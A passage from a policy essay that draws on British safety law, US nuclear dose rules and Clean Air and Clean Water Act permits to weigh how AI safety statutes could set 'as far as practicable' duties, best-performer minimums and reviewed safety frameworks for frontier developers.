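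The burden looks modest by the NRC's own figures. The agency estimates that the whole package of changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, although it could not put a number on every benefit. In 2021 it rejected a request to abolish ALARA, explaining that the duty required only reasonable measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told McDermott that the NRC should improve the duty, which already allows trade-offs, instead of removing it. Kathryn Higley, who heads a national radiation council, illustrated why trade-offs matter with the example of a respirator, which lowers a worker's dose but also slows the worker down and can cause heat stress that does more harm than the radiation.

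Under the proposal, plants would have to take stricter precautions as doses passed fixed levels below the limit. An AI law could copy this by limiting how often a model's safeguards may fail and requiring extra monitoring at half that rate. Developers would know what they had to do. But those that stayed below the lowest level would have no duty to improve, so the law would lose part of what the qualified duty was meant to add.

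### Air pollution and the best performers

British and nuclear regulators had to choose a tolerable level of risk, but Section 112(d) of the US Clean Air Act lets the EPA base its minimum on what some plants already achieve. The section, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), covers toxic pollutants such as those that cause cancer, and it works in stages.

EPA first divides plants into categories, such as coke ovens or boat factories, and may subdivide these by class, type or size. It then finds the minimum for each category. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant does in practice. For existing plants, the minimum is the average achieved by the best-performing 12% or, in a category with fewer than 30 plants, by the best five. The paragraph that sets these minimums does not mention cost.

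EPA next asks whether plants could go beyond the minimum. The Act requires EPA to set the standard at the greatest reduction it finds achievable after considering cost, energy use and other environmental effects. EPA can therefore decline to go beyond the minimum because of cost, but cost is not a ground for going below it.

Suppose a category has six existing plants that emit 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 15 tonnes of a pollutant for the same output. The best five average 3 tonnes, so the plants that emit 4, 5 and 15 must cut to 3, even if one of them cannot afford to. EPA might find that every plant could reach 2 tonnes at a reasonable cost and set the standard there, or it might find that cutting the extra tonne would cost too much and leave the standard at 3. A new plant must emit no more than 1 tonne from the start.

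In the later stages, EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and revise it as necessary in light of new technology. Within eight years of setting the first standard, it must also examine the remaining risk and add a stricter standard if one is needed to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". For pollutants that may cause cancer, it must issue a further standard if the most exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk is 1 in a million or more.

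This last stage is essential because even the best plant in a dirty industry may be dangerous. The first minimum is absolute for each plant but depends on what the industry has achieved, so on its own it would permit any risk that the best performers had not removed.

### A best-performer minimum for AI

Legislators could use the same method to set a minimum for AI developers without calculating the probability of catastrophe. A regulator would test every leading developer's safeguards and use the results to set the standard.

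Suppose five developers sell models of similar ability, and government testers try to get instructions for making a pathogen from each developer's models. The testers succeed in 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8% of attempts. The rule for existing plants sets the minimum at the average of the best five, here the whole industry. That average is 4%, so the developers at 6% and 8% would have to improve.

That rule works badly in such a small industry, because one developer's poor performance can raise the average enough to relax the standard for another. If the worst performer's failure rate were 28% instead of 8%, the average would rise to 8%, and the developer at 6% would no longer have to do anything.

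The rule for new plants avoids this. If the law treated each new model as a new plant, every new model would have to match the most careful developer's 1%. Since companies replace their models often, most models in use would soon meet that standard. The rule would also partly address the worry that "state of the art" duties let developers lower their standards together. If most developers became less careful, the standard would not loosen as long as one of them kept to it, and a standard already written into regulations would stay until the regulator changed it.

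Developers would have a reason to compete on safety, because rivals could not release new models until they matched the leader on safety. They would also have a reason to describe new models as updates. The Clean Air Act has the same problem, because it holds a modified plant to the minimum for existing plants but a newly built or reconstructed one to the stricter minimum. An AI law would also need to distinguish new models from updates, perhaps by how much new training a model has had or whether its dangerous abilities have grown.

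#### What developers would have to have in common

The first requirement is a common test. A 1% failure rate against an amateur is hard to compare with a 3% failure rate against a team of biologists who spend a month on the attack. A single body would have to test every model on the same tasks, using equally skilled attackers who have the same amount of time. Developers' own results would not be adequate, because each company could choose a test that suited its model.

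The regulator would also have to compare models that are similarly useful. A model that refuses every biology question will never reveal how to make a pathogen, but it will not help a vaccine researcher either. If it counted as the best performer, other developers would have to make their models refuse those questions too. The regulator could avoid this by measuring how many legitimate questions each model answers and comparing only models that reach a set level.

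Comparing models of similar ability is harder. A 3% failure rate in a safeguard matters more on a model that can guide an expert than on one that repeats a textbook, so a regulator might compare only models of equal ability. But then the most capable model would have no minimum, because it has no equal, even though it may be the most dangerous. The regulator could hold that model at least to the standard of the next most capable one, then decide case by case what more it needs. The Clean Air Act similarly provides for case-by-case decisions on new plants when EPA has not yet set a limit for them.

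Downloadable models are a further difficulty because users can remove the filters from their own copies. A developer that publishes its model therefore could not match the safeguards of one that keeps its model on its own servers. Developers of downloadable models would probably ask for a separate category. If the regulator agreed, it would base the minimum for that category on other models with removable safeguards.

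Some protections, such as security against theft, have no failure rate to compare, because nobody can count the thefts they prevented. Where EPA cannot feasibly set or enforce an emission limit, the Clean Air Act lets it require particular equipment or working practices instead. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to adopt the leader's controls on who can copy a model. That might expose the leader's methods. The Clean Air Act addresses this risk by barring its standards from compromising trade secrets. A rule about test results would reveal less, because rivals would have to meet the required score without learning how the leader did it.

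Even a fair comparison would measure only how developers perform relative to one another. If the best developer used package B, its 1 in 5,000 risk would become the minimum standard for new models, even though that risk is twice the limit in the invented law. Legislators regulating AI would therefore also need a review of remaining risk like the Clean Air Act's, but much sooner than the Act's eight years, because none of the leading chatbots of 2026 existed eight years earlier.

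### Finding a number someone can defend

A fixed minimum needs a number, and a developer whose model fails to meet it will dispute that number. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of it. They add that choosing the limit involves deciding how to weigh harms, benefits and the cost of safeguards, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that choice.

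HSE and the NRC had to make that choice too, since neither had discovered a naturally safe level. HSE compared its limit with the risks of the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and in 1991 the NRC set its limit so that a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. People can disagree with either comparison, but both are explicit. An AI legislator could make a similar comparison, although people who take dangerous jobs usually know about the risk and are paid for it, while the victims of an AI disaster might not have known about the risk or been paid to take it. HSE's stricter limits for the public would therefore be a better starting point.

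Whoever enforces the rule does not have to measure risk directly either. For most hazardous substances, HSE could not say how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer, so it limited the concentration in the air, which inspectors could measure. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, in which companies would define the risk they are willing to accept, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A legislator could choose the acceptable risk publicly and leave the regulator to translate it into tests, although a mistake in the translation could expose the public to more risk than the legislator intended.

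A minimum based on the best performer is harder for a developer to call impossible, because a competitor with a similar model already meets it. But this shows only that the standard is achievable. The regulator would still need some view of how much risk is tolerable when reviewing the remaining danger.

### Whether the minimum becomes the target

Another objection is that companies will treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of them. The British and American figures suggest this need not happen. Even in mining, the British death rate was about a fifteenth of HSE's upper limit for workers. According to NRC data, American workers who received a measurable radiation dose in 2023 averaged 0.16 rem, about 3% of the legal limit.

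Those gaps do not prove that the qualified duty caused the improvement. Both limits were lenient to begin with, and an average can hide a few people close to the limit. Nuclear plants also save money by keeping doses low, because work in high-radiation areas takes longer and needs more checks. The NRC expects this incentive to keep doses down without ALARA. If the NRC removes the duty, later doses will give some evidence of how much it mattered, although plants may keep their existing programmes.

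Competition for customers gives AI developers less reason to exceed a minimum voluntarily. The duty to do more would therefore depend heavily on enforcement. If an AI law copied HSE's loose upper limits without its inspectors, the minimum could become the only real requirement.

A best-performer minimum would reduce this problem if the regulator recalculated it regularly. In the example with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8%, the two worst developers might improve only to the required 4%. The industry average would then fall to 2.8%, which would become the next minimum for existing models. If the three developers with higher failure rates improved only to that level, the average would fall to about 2.3%. The minimum would keep approaching the best developer's 1% without anyone volunteering to exceed it, but it could not go below 1% until that developer improved or the review of remaining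 risk required more.

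## What "maximum extent practicable" did in United States water permits

Since 1987, the Clean Water Act has required American cities to reduce pollution from their storm drains "to the maximum extent practicable." It also lets regulators impose fixed limits. Cities, environmental groups and regulators have fought in court over both kinds of requirement, so storm drain permits show how a feasibility qualifier works in practice. None of the AI laws and bills described earlier uses the phrase to set a safety duty, so the permits can help legislators choose their wording but do not settle what any existing AI law means.

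### Two limits in an ordinary permit

The Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge pollutants from a pipe or similar outlet into the nation's waters without a permit. EPA, or a state acting in its place, issues the permits. Under the U.S. Code (2013), a permit can last no more than five years, so the regulator has a regular chance to tighten it.

An ordinary permit contains two kinds of limit, as the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Browner* (1999). The technology limit requires a discharger to do as well as the "best practicable control technology currently available" allows. The water quality limit depends on the water that receives the discharge. Each state sets standards for its waters, such as the most copper a river may contain, and the permit must include any stricter limit needed to meet them, whether or not that limit is practicable.

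Suppose a factory is the only source of copper in a river that can take 10 kilograms a day without breaking its water quality standard. The factory discharges 40 kilograms a day, and the best practicable equipment would cut that to 15. The technology limit is therefore 15, but the water quality limit is 10, so the factory must reach 10 even if it has to produce less. If the river could take 20 kilograms, the factory would still have to cut its discharge to 15. Industry therefore has both an absolute duty and a qualified one, much as it does under the rules for toxic air pollutants.

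### Why cities got a looser standard

Storm drains are harder to regulate in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stormwater Permits*, they carry rain and melted snow away from urban areas, and for many years national water programmes concentrated on factory wastewater and sewage instead. Rain washes sediment, metals, bacteria and litter off roofs, roads and lawns that the city does not own. The city cannot stop the rain the way a factory can slow production, and blocking the drains would flood the streets.

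EPA first tried to exempt most stormwater from permits. In 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no power to do so. EPA then issued proposed or final stormwater rules in five years between 1980 and 1988, and opponents challenged them. In 1987 Congress added section 402(p) to the Clean Water Act, which treats industry and cities differently.

Permits for industrial stormwater must meet all the usual requirements, including the water quality limit. Permits for city storm sewers must effectively prohibit anything but stormwater from entering the drains. Under paragraph (3)(B)(iii), they must also "require controls to reduce the discharge of pollutants to the maximum extent practicable". The same paragraph lets the regulator go beyond this qualified duty by adding "such other provisions" as it "determines appropriate" for controlling the pollutants.

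Congress did not define "maximum extent practicable", and EPA chose not to either. The agency applied the standard to larger cities in 1990. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System* (1999) extended the programme to storm sewers serving fewer than 100,000 people. In that rule, the agency said it had "intentionally not provided a precise definition" because cities needed flexibility to find what worked locally.

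Each small city was to choose its own measures in six areas: public education, public participation, illegal discharges into the drains, runoff from building sites, runoff from finished developments, and the city's own maintenance work. EPA expected these measures to protect the water during the first two or three permits. If they did not, the city would have to expand or improve them in the next permit. A city that began by sweeping its streets might later have to build ponds that let dirt settle before the water reached the river.

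The plan would have made the qualified duty stricter over time, as supporters of such duties say should happen. But it depended on someone checking the river and then judging whether the city could do more.

Cities had reason to prefer the flexible standard to numerical limits. When Abilene and Irving in Texas objected to conditions in their draft permits, EPA offered them permits with numerical limits on their discharges instead. Both cities declined and kept negotiating over the management programmes.

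### What regulators may demand

*Defenders of Wildlife v. Browner* concerned permits for Phoenix, Tucson, Tempe, Mesa and Pima County in Arizona. The permits required structures such as detention basins and infiltration ponds, as well as programmes to remove illegal discharges. Defenders of Wildlife, an environmental group, wanted numerical limits that would ensure the cities met the state's water quality standards.

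EPA agreed with the group that the Act required cities to comply strictly with those standards, but thought the basins and programmes would achieve this without numerical limits. The cities argued that the Act did not require strict compliance at all, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Congress had expressly applied the usual limits to industry and used different words for cities in the next paragraph, and the court presumed the difference was deliberate. Everyone in the case accepted that "maximum extent practicable" was the lesser standard. If cities also had to meet the stricter one, the lesser one would have no effect.

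The cities then argued that EPA had no authority to demand strict compliance. The court rejected this because of the clause on "such other provisions". It held that EPA could require cities to meet the water quality standards or require less, using either numeric limits or management practices, and it upheld the permits.

The group had raised only the legal question, so the court did not decide whether Arizona's basins would clean the water. Its ruling shows what a regulator was allowed to accept, but not whether the measures worked.

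Judges would probably read a similar contrast in an AI statute the same way. If one clause required the largest developers to meet a fixed threshold and the next required smaller developers to reduce risk as far as practicable, the smaller developers would have a good argument that the threshold did not bind them. A clause allowing the regulator to add "other provisions" would let it impose the threshold on them anyway. Legislators who want a qualified duty but also want the regulator to be able to set fixed limits should therefore write that power into the law, since a court might not infer it from the word "practicable". Even then, the regulator might not use the power, as in Arizona, where EPA settled for management practices.

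At the time of the Arizona ruling in 1999, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The Arizona ruling would survive the change because the court found the Act clear, but an AI regulator that relied on its own reading of an undefined word such as "practicable" would now be in a weaker position. A clause that expressly lets the regulator decide what is appropriate would put it in a stronger position.

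### Cities that set their own standard

The 1999 rule let small cities join a general permit, a single document covering many similar dischargers. Normally a general permit contains all the requirements, and each discharger files a short notice agreeing to them. But under this rule the notice also contained the city's own list of measures, which nobody had to approve. A city that carried out its measures counted under the rule as having reduced pollution to the maximum extent practicable.

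The rule treated a city as meeting the standard if it carried out its plan, so a city could comply fully by promising to hand out leaflets and inspect a few drains, and then doing so. EPA told the Ninth Circuit that its permits were not "paper tigers", because the agency, the states and citizens could all sue. But a lawsuit could do little about a weak plan that the city was carrying out.

The court ruled against EPA in *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003, reproduced on Justia). It found that nothing stopped a city from "misunderstanding or misrepresenting" its situation and proposing measures that fell far short of what was practicable, because no one would check whether its decision was reasonable or even made in good faith. Cities could still design their own programmes, but a regulator had to give each one "meaningful review", and the public had to be able to see the plans and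 ask for a hearing.

The court objected to letting the regulated party decide alone what the qualifier required, not to the qualifier itself. It did not say how strict the review had to be, so a regulator that approved modest plans after reading them carefully might have satisfied the ruling.

Its reasoning depended on the wording of the Clean Water Act, which says that each permit must "require controls" that meet the standard. A permit based on an unread plan did not require such controls. An AI law that only required developers to publish a safety framework and follow it would not give a court similar grounds to order a review. Legislators who want someone to judge a developer's claim about what is practicable would have to say so in the statute.

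### The 2016 rule on clear terms

EPA took 13 years to replace the part of the rule that the court had rejected. The new rule (EPA, 2016) let regulators either put every requirement into the general permit or issue a basic permit and then add terms for each city after reviewing its plans and hearing from the public. In both cases the regulator, rather than the city, decides what the standard requires. The agency also deleted the sentence under which a city met the standard by carrying out its own plan.

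The rule requires permit terms to be "clear, specific, and measurable". EPA gave examples of terms that would fail. A duty to inspect building sites "at a frequency determined by the permittee" sets no minimum against which to measure a city's compliance. A duty to write a public education plan, with no required contents or deadlines, would let a city comply by doing almost anything.

Feasibility qualifiers also fail unless the permit defines them. EPA listed "if feasible", "if practicable" and even "to the maximum extent practicable" among the phrases that leave a city unsure what it must do. A permit could use such a phrase if it included a definition, for example that "infeasible" means technologically impossible, or not economically practicable and achievable in light of the best industry practice. "Maximum extent practicable" remains the legal standard that a permit must meet, but a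 permit cannot simply repeat the phrase and leave the city to interpret it.

In EPA's example of a good permit term, a city must carry out four public education activities a year from a list, including one that reaches every public school in the area. The city chooses the other three activities and the curriculum, and it does not need a new permit to replace a curriculum that does not work. An inspector can tell at the end of the year whether the city has complied.

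The inspector cannot tell whether the river is cleaner. The city would comply by giving four lessons on stormwater, whether or not they changed what people pour down their drains. The rule permits numerical limits but does not require them, and EPA stressed that greater detail does not necessarily make a permit stricter. A rule requiring an AI developer to run four specified tests before each release would have the same weakness if the developer could release the model regardless of the results.

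Some groups asked EPA to replace "clear, specific, and measurable" with "focused, flexible, and effective". EPA answered that a permit could have those qualities as long as its terms were also clear, specific and measurable. EPA estimated that the rule would cost about $560,000 to $605,000 a year, all of it paid by regulators, because the rule did not change what the law required of cities. A regulator reviewing AI safeguards would need much more money and expertise, because nobody has as much experience with frontier models as drainage engineers have with settling ponds.

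### What happened to the water

A committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the stormwater programme for EPA in 2009. It cited figures in which urban stormwater was the main source of impairment for 13% of rivers, 18% of lakes and 32% of estuaries, although urban areas covered only about 3% of the country's land. The committee thought the existing approach was unlikely to control the problem and recommended major changes, including permits based on river basins instead of city boundaries.

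Those percentages show that stormwater did a lot of damage for the amount of land it came from, but not how much worse the water would have been without permits. Cities grew during those years, and new roads and roofs increase runoff, so a permit could reduce the pollution from each street while the total still rose. In 2016, more than 25 years after its first stormwater rule for cities, EPA still called stormwater a significant cause of poor water quality.

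The qualifier is not necessarily to blame for these results. Suppose, for example, that a river will meet its copper standard only if a city cuts the copper in its runoff by 60%. Practicable measures could cut it by 40%, but the city has adopted a plan that cuts it by 15%.

| Cut in copper | Size of cut | Gap to the next line | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the city's plan achieves | 15% | 25 points | The city did less than the law required, and nobody made it do more |
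| What is practicable | 40% | 20 points | The qualifier did not require more |
| What the river needs | 60% | None | None |

The river is 45 percentage points short of what it needs. The qualifier accounts for only 20 of those points, because full compliance would have reached only 40%. The other 25 come from weak plans, monitoring and enforcement. An absolute duty would have made the whole shortfall illegal, but a regulator that failed to notice the 25-point gap might have missed the rest as well.

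This calculation is hard to do for a real city because EPA did not define what was practicable. Without a figure for that, a regulator can see that the river is dirty but cannot tell whether the city broke the law or the law required too little, which makes the effect of an undefined qualifier hard to measure.

The committee found plenty of evidence for the other causes. Permits gave cities and companies wide discretion to set their own standards and monitor themselves. Regulators had too little money and staff to supervise more than half a million stormwater permit holders, over five times the number of wastewater permit holders. The committee also criticised the monitoring of industrial stormwater, even though industry had to meet the stricter limits by law. This suggests that strict wording achieves little when few people check the discharge.

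Some polluters had no duty under the programme. In the 2003 case, EPA estimated that about 100,000 facilities with discharges similar or identical to those of regulated industry needed no permit. The court was troubled that the reasons for the distinction were purely administrative, but it let EPA leave these facilities out of the national programme and add them case by case. An EPA guide to city stormwater permits (2023) still described many stormwater discharges as unregulated. These discharges could keep a river dirty even if the city did everything practicable.

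Money is harder to separate from the qualifier, because a measure that a city cannot pay for may not seem practicable. The British workplace test avoids this problem by ignoring the employer's finances. EPA's 1999 rule did not exclude a city's finances, so a city council that refused to raise money for its drains could weaken its own legal duty. The vague standard may also have reduced funding. Before the 2016 rule, some small cities told EPA that more certain permit terms would help them win local political support and funding.

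EPA began work on a national stormwater rule after the committee's report, but in 2014 it announced it would defer the rule and instead offer cities incentives and technical help. On balance, this history is stronger evidence against leaving a feasibility qualifier undefined and unreviewed than against using one at all. A defined qualifier with good monitoring might still have left many rivers short of their standards, but few cities had a permit under which this could have been tested.

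### Los Angeles and the monitoring stations

Some city permits also contained absolute terms. The 2001 permit for Los Angeles County's storm sewers prohibited discharges that caused or contributed to a violation of water quality standards. California's regulators imposed this prohibition using the power that the Arizona case confirmed.

Between 2002 and 2008, monitoring stations in the Los Angeles, San Gabriel and Santa Clara rivers and Malibu Creek repeatedly recorded pollution above the permitted levels. The pollutants included aluminium, copper, cyanide, zinc and faecal bacteria. In 2008 the Natural Resources Defense Council and Santa Monica Baykeeper, two environmental groups, sued the county and its flood control district.

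The defendants could contest the case without disputing the readings. The district's area contained 85 cities, about 2,800 miles of underground drains and an estimated 120,000 street inlets, and polluted water at a monitoring station might have come from any of them. The trial judge thought the groups had not shown which discharges carried the pollution.

The Ninth Circuit held the district liable for the Los Angeles and San Gabriel rivers because polluted water flowed past the monitoring stations, out of concrete channels and into natural stretches of the same rivers. In 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because water moving from one part of a river to another is not a discharge. The Court did not decide whether the monitoring data could prove a breach in some other way.

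Later that year the Ninth Circuit held that they could. The permit had set up the monitoring to check whether the sewer operators were complying, so readings above the limits made the county and the district liable. The groups did not have to trace the copper to a particular drain. Requiring that would have largely defeated the purpose of the monitoring, because water from many drains mixed before it reached a station.

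The absolute term let the groups win with the operators' own data. Under the qualified duty alone, that data would have proved much less, because the county could have replied that it was already doing everything practicable. The groups would then have needed experts to argue about street sweeping and settling ponds.

The groups' win did not quickly clean the rivers. In 2012, while the case was still going on, the regional water board replaced the permit with one under which local governments counted as complying with the water quality limits while they developed and carried out approved plans for their river basins. A trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2016, eight years after the groups had sued. The old permit had stayed in force for about 11 years, although permits are supposed to last no more than five.

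The litigation suggests that an AI law with a fixed threshold should specify which measurement proves a breach. If the law made a government test decisive, a developer could not escape liability by arguing about how the model's training had produced a dangerous ability. But the rulings rest on the terms of one permit, so they do not establish that monitoring data prove a breach wherever a law sets a limit. A court might want more evidence if an AI statute did not mention any test. A lawsuit that takes eight years, as this one did, could also do little about a model that could cause a catastrophe within months of its release.

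### San Francisco and the end result

San Francisco has pipes that carry sewage and stormwater together. When heavy rain overwhelms them, some of the mixture flows into the Pacific Ocean. Because these pipes carry sewage, the ordinary limits apply to them instead of the "maximum extent practicable" standard.

San Francisco's 2019 permit for its Oceanside treatment plant prohibited the city from contributing to a breach of any water quality standard in the receiving waters, and from creating pollution, contamination or a nuisance as state law defined them. The city complained that these terms made it responsible for the state of the ocean without specifying what it had to do.

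In *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. The majority held that EPA lacks the authority to impose "end-result" provisions, its name for terms that make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the receiving water (SCOTUSblog, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*).

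Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied partly on the wording of the Act, which authorises "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, he read "limitation" to mean a restriction "imposed from without", which excluded an instruction that left the permit holder to work out how to keep the ocean clean.

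He also relied on history. Before 1972, federal law worked backwards from dirty water to the polluters who might have caused it, and Congress abandoned that approach. The Act now protects a discharger from penalties if it follows its permit. An end-result term would weaken that protection, because a city could take every step in its permit and still face penalties if the water turned out dirty. The majority was also concerned about waters with several polluters, where an end-result term does not specify how much each one must cut its pollution.

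Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the four dissenters on this point. In the passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, she said the permit authorised only discharges that did not push water quality below the standard, and left the city to plan how to comply. She argued that a restriction is still a limitation even if the person bound by it has to work out how to meet it. The factory law in Frost's case worked the same way, requiring a secure fence and leaving the employer to design it.

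Eight of the nine justices rejected San Francisco's other argument, that every limit in a permit must be a limit on the discharge itself. A permit can still require particular practices and set numeric limits on the discharge. The discharger may have to work out how to meet a numeric limit, but it can measure its own discharge and know whether it has complied.

#### After the ruling

Regulators now have to turn water quality goals into instructions for each discharger. EPA has started with its permit for construction sites in the areas where it issues permits itself. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes 2027 Construction General Permit for Public Comment*, an article by the law firm that represented San Francisco, the current permit requires builders to control discharges "as necessary to meet applicable water quality standards". EPA has proposed to drop that condition and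 rely on visible signs in the discharge, such as floating, settled or suspended solids. The current permit expires in February 2027.

The proposed terms will be easier for a builder to follow, but they could miss a pollutant that nobody can see, such as dissolved metal, which does not float or settle. The old term covered dissolved metal without naming it, just as a general duty of care covers an AI danger that no capability threshold mentions.

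The ruling has not yet removed end-result terms from existing permits. In a case against the Californian city of Sunnyvale, a trial judge let an environmental group enforce them. According to the National Law Review's *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything*, he applied the Supreme Court's decision to what EPA may put into a permit, and an older Ninth Circuit decision to what citizens may enforce once the terms are in it. A higher court could still disagree with him.

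It is also unclear whether the ruling applies to city storm drains. The majority interpreted the section on water quality limits, which the Arizona case had held does not bind cities. Regulators add strict terms to storm drain permits under a separate clause on "such other provisions". Lawyers for California's state water board have concluded that the ruling does not apply to stormwater permits. Mondaq's *WOTUS Snapshots*, a legal commentary, calls that reading counterintuitive, presumably because an end-result term creates the same uncertainty for a city whichever section authorises it.

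#### What the ruling means for an AI statute

The Supreme Court interpreted one phrase in the Clean Water Act. It did not hold that the Constitution bars Congress from making people responsible for results. Congress could still pass an AI law that prohibits developers from releasing a model above a stated level of risk and leaves them to work out how to get below it. But if Congress gave an AI regulator only a general power to impose "limitations", developers would cite this case against any order that set a goal without specifying the steps.

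The case also shows where a fixed limit is easiest to defend. The following terms run from the vaguest to the broadest.

| Term in a water permit | What an inspector checks | Legal position | A similar term for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce pollution to the maximum extent practicable, with no definition | Nothing definite | Too vague for small city permits since the 2016 rule | Make the model as safe as practicable |
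| Carry out four listed education activities a year | Whether the activities took place | Allowed | Run four listed tests before release |
| Discharge no more than a fixed amount of copper | The discharge | Allowed | Let testers obtain weapons instructions in no more than 1% of attempts |
| Do not contribute to a breach of the water's standard | The river or ocean | Barred in ordinary permits; disputed for storm drains | Do not raise the national risk of catastrophe above a fixed level |

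A limit on test results resembles the limit on copper. It is absolute, but the developer controls the results and can measure them before release. A limit on the national risk of catastrophe resembles the limit on the ocean, because that risk also depends on rival models, criminals and how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves. A developer could therefore exceed the limit because of something another company did.

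An AI regulator required to specify the steps might choose safeguards that were already out of date, because it would often know less about a model than its developer does. EPA, by contrast, can draw on decades of engineering when it tells a city which basins to build. If the AI law also protected any developer that followed the regulator's instructions, as the Clean Water Act protects permit holders, a developer could release a dangerous model with outdated safeguards and have a complete defence. Legislators could prevent this by withholding the protection from a developer that knows, or has good reason to know, that the specified safeguards are not working.

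## How inadequate AI safety measures can count as compliant

City storm drain permits let weak plans count as full compliance, and AI rules could do the same for developers in at least five ways. In each, the developer could practicably have made its model safer, but the law would not treat its failure to do so as a breach. Most of these weaknesses depend on who applies the duty and what they check, so legislators could often fix them without making the duty absolute. Developers' published safety frameworks show how much discretion the companies have left themselves.

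### What twelve companies promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve that did. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral AI, had not published a framework.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something. They weighted the criteria by importance within four groups and counted the groups equally. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it.

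Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The table's final column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best promise any company made on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best promise on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
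| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The imaginary company's score of 28% on setting limits looks too low. It is the same as OpenAI's, although G42 (an Emirati company) and Google DeepMind did much better than OpenAI on some criteria in that group. The overall score of 51% should therefore be higher too.

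The most common gaps concern what a regulator would most need to know. No company stated the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm could be before it would stop. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Almost none had a process for finding dangers not already on its list. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

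The scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework scores badly, while a company that breaks detailed promises can score well. Elon Musk's company xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything dangerous. Low scores are partly due to the comparison with nuclear engineers, who have had decades to develop their practices.

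The ranking also warrants caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, considered more than the frameworks and therefore put Google DeepMind far ahead. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored.

For a law like California's SB 53, though, scoring the written framework makes sense, because the state cannot enforce a promise that the framework leaves out.

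### The developer decides what is feasible

A duty to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" can end up requiring only what the developer considers feasible. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act is vulnerable to this because most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance before sale. Suppose a hiring-software company knows of a technique for reducing bias, but its engineers decide it won't work with their system. They may be right, or they may not want to rebuild the system. Nobody outside the company will find out which is true unless an authority later opens a case.

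The frameworks leave similar decisions to senior managers. Under OpenAI's, the company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made it. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on whether they have an executive responsible for challenging or overseeing risk decisions. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, which is a real check, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

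To stop inadequate measures from counting as compliant in this way, a law needs to let an outsider reject the developer's reasoning before release. It should also make the developer prove that a safeguard was infeasible, as British law does for employers.

### The duty is to follow a plan the developer wrote

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the middle tier of the federal FRONTIER Act all require a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that commits to little in its framework can comply without doing much.

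xAI says in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". If xAI left a dangerous system running, it would be hard to show that it had violated this provision. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

Companies can also change the plan. An early draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August 2025 omitted them. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a law that enforced only the current framework would not have covered their removal.

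Enforcing companies' safety frameworks may encourage companies to write vaguer ones. A company that promises to keep successful attacks below 1% could be fined if the rate reaches 2%, while a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards risks much less. The frameworks already differ widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some commit a company to deleting a dangerous model, while others mention only a pause in development.

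Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the lighter duty for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. He compares it to a professor glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, which is much quicker than judging the argument. That saves effort, but a company's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its model is. King notes that the top tier requires both high revenue and high spending, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion without entering it. If that company had no revenue, it would also fall outside the middle tier and would not have to write a framework.

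The remedy is to control what goes into the plan. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could do this if regulators made them "clear, specific, and measurable", as storm drain permits must now be. A law could also hold each model to the framework in force when its training began, unless a later version was stricter.

### Common practice becomes the measure

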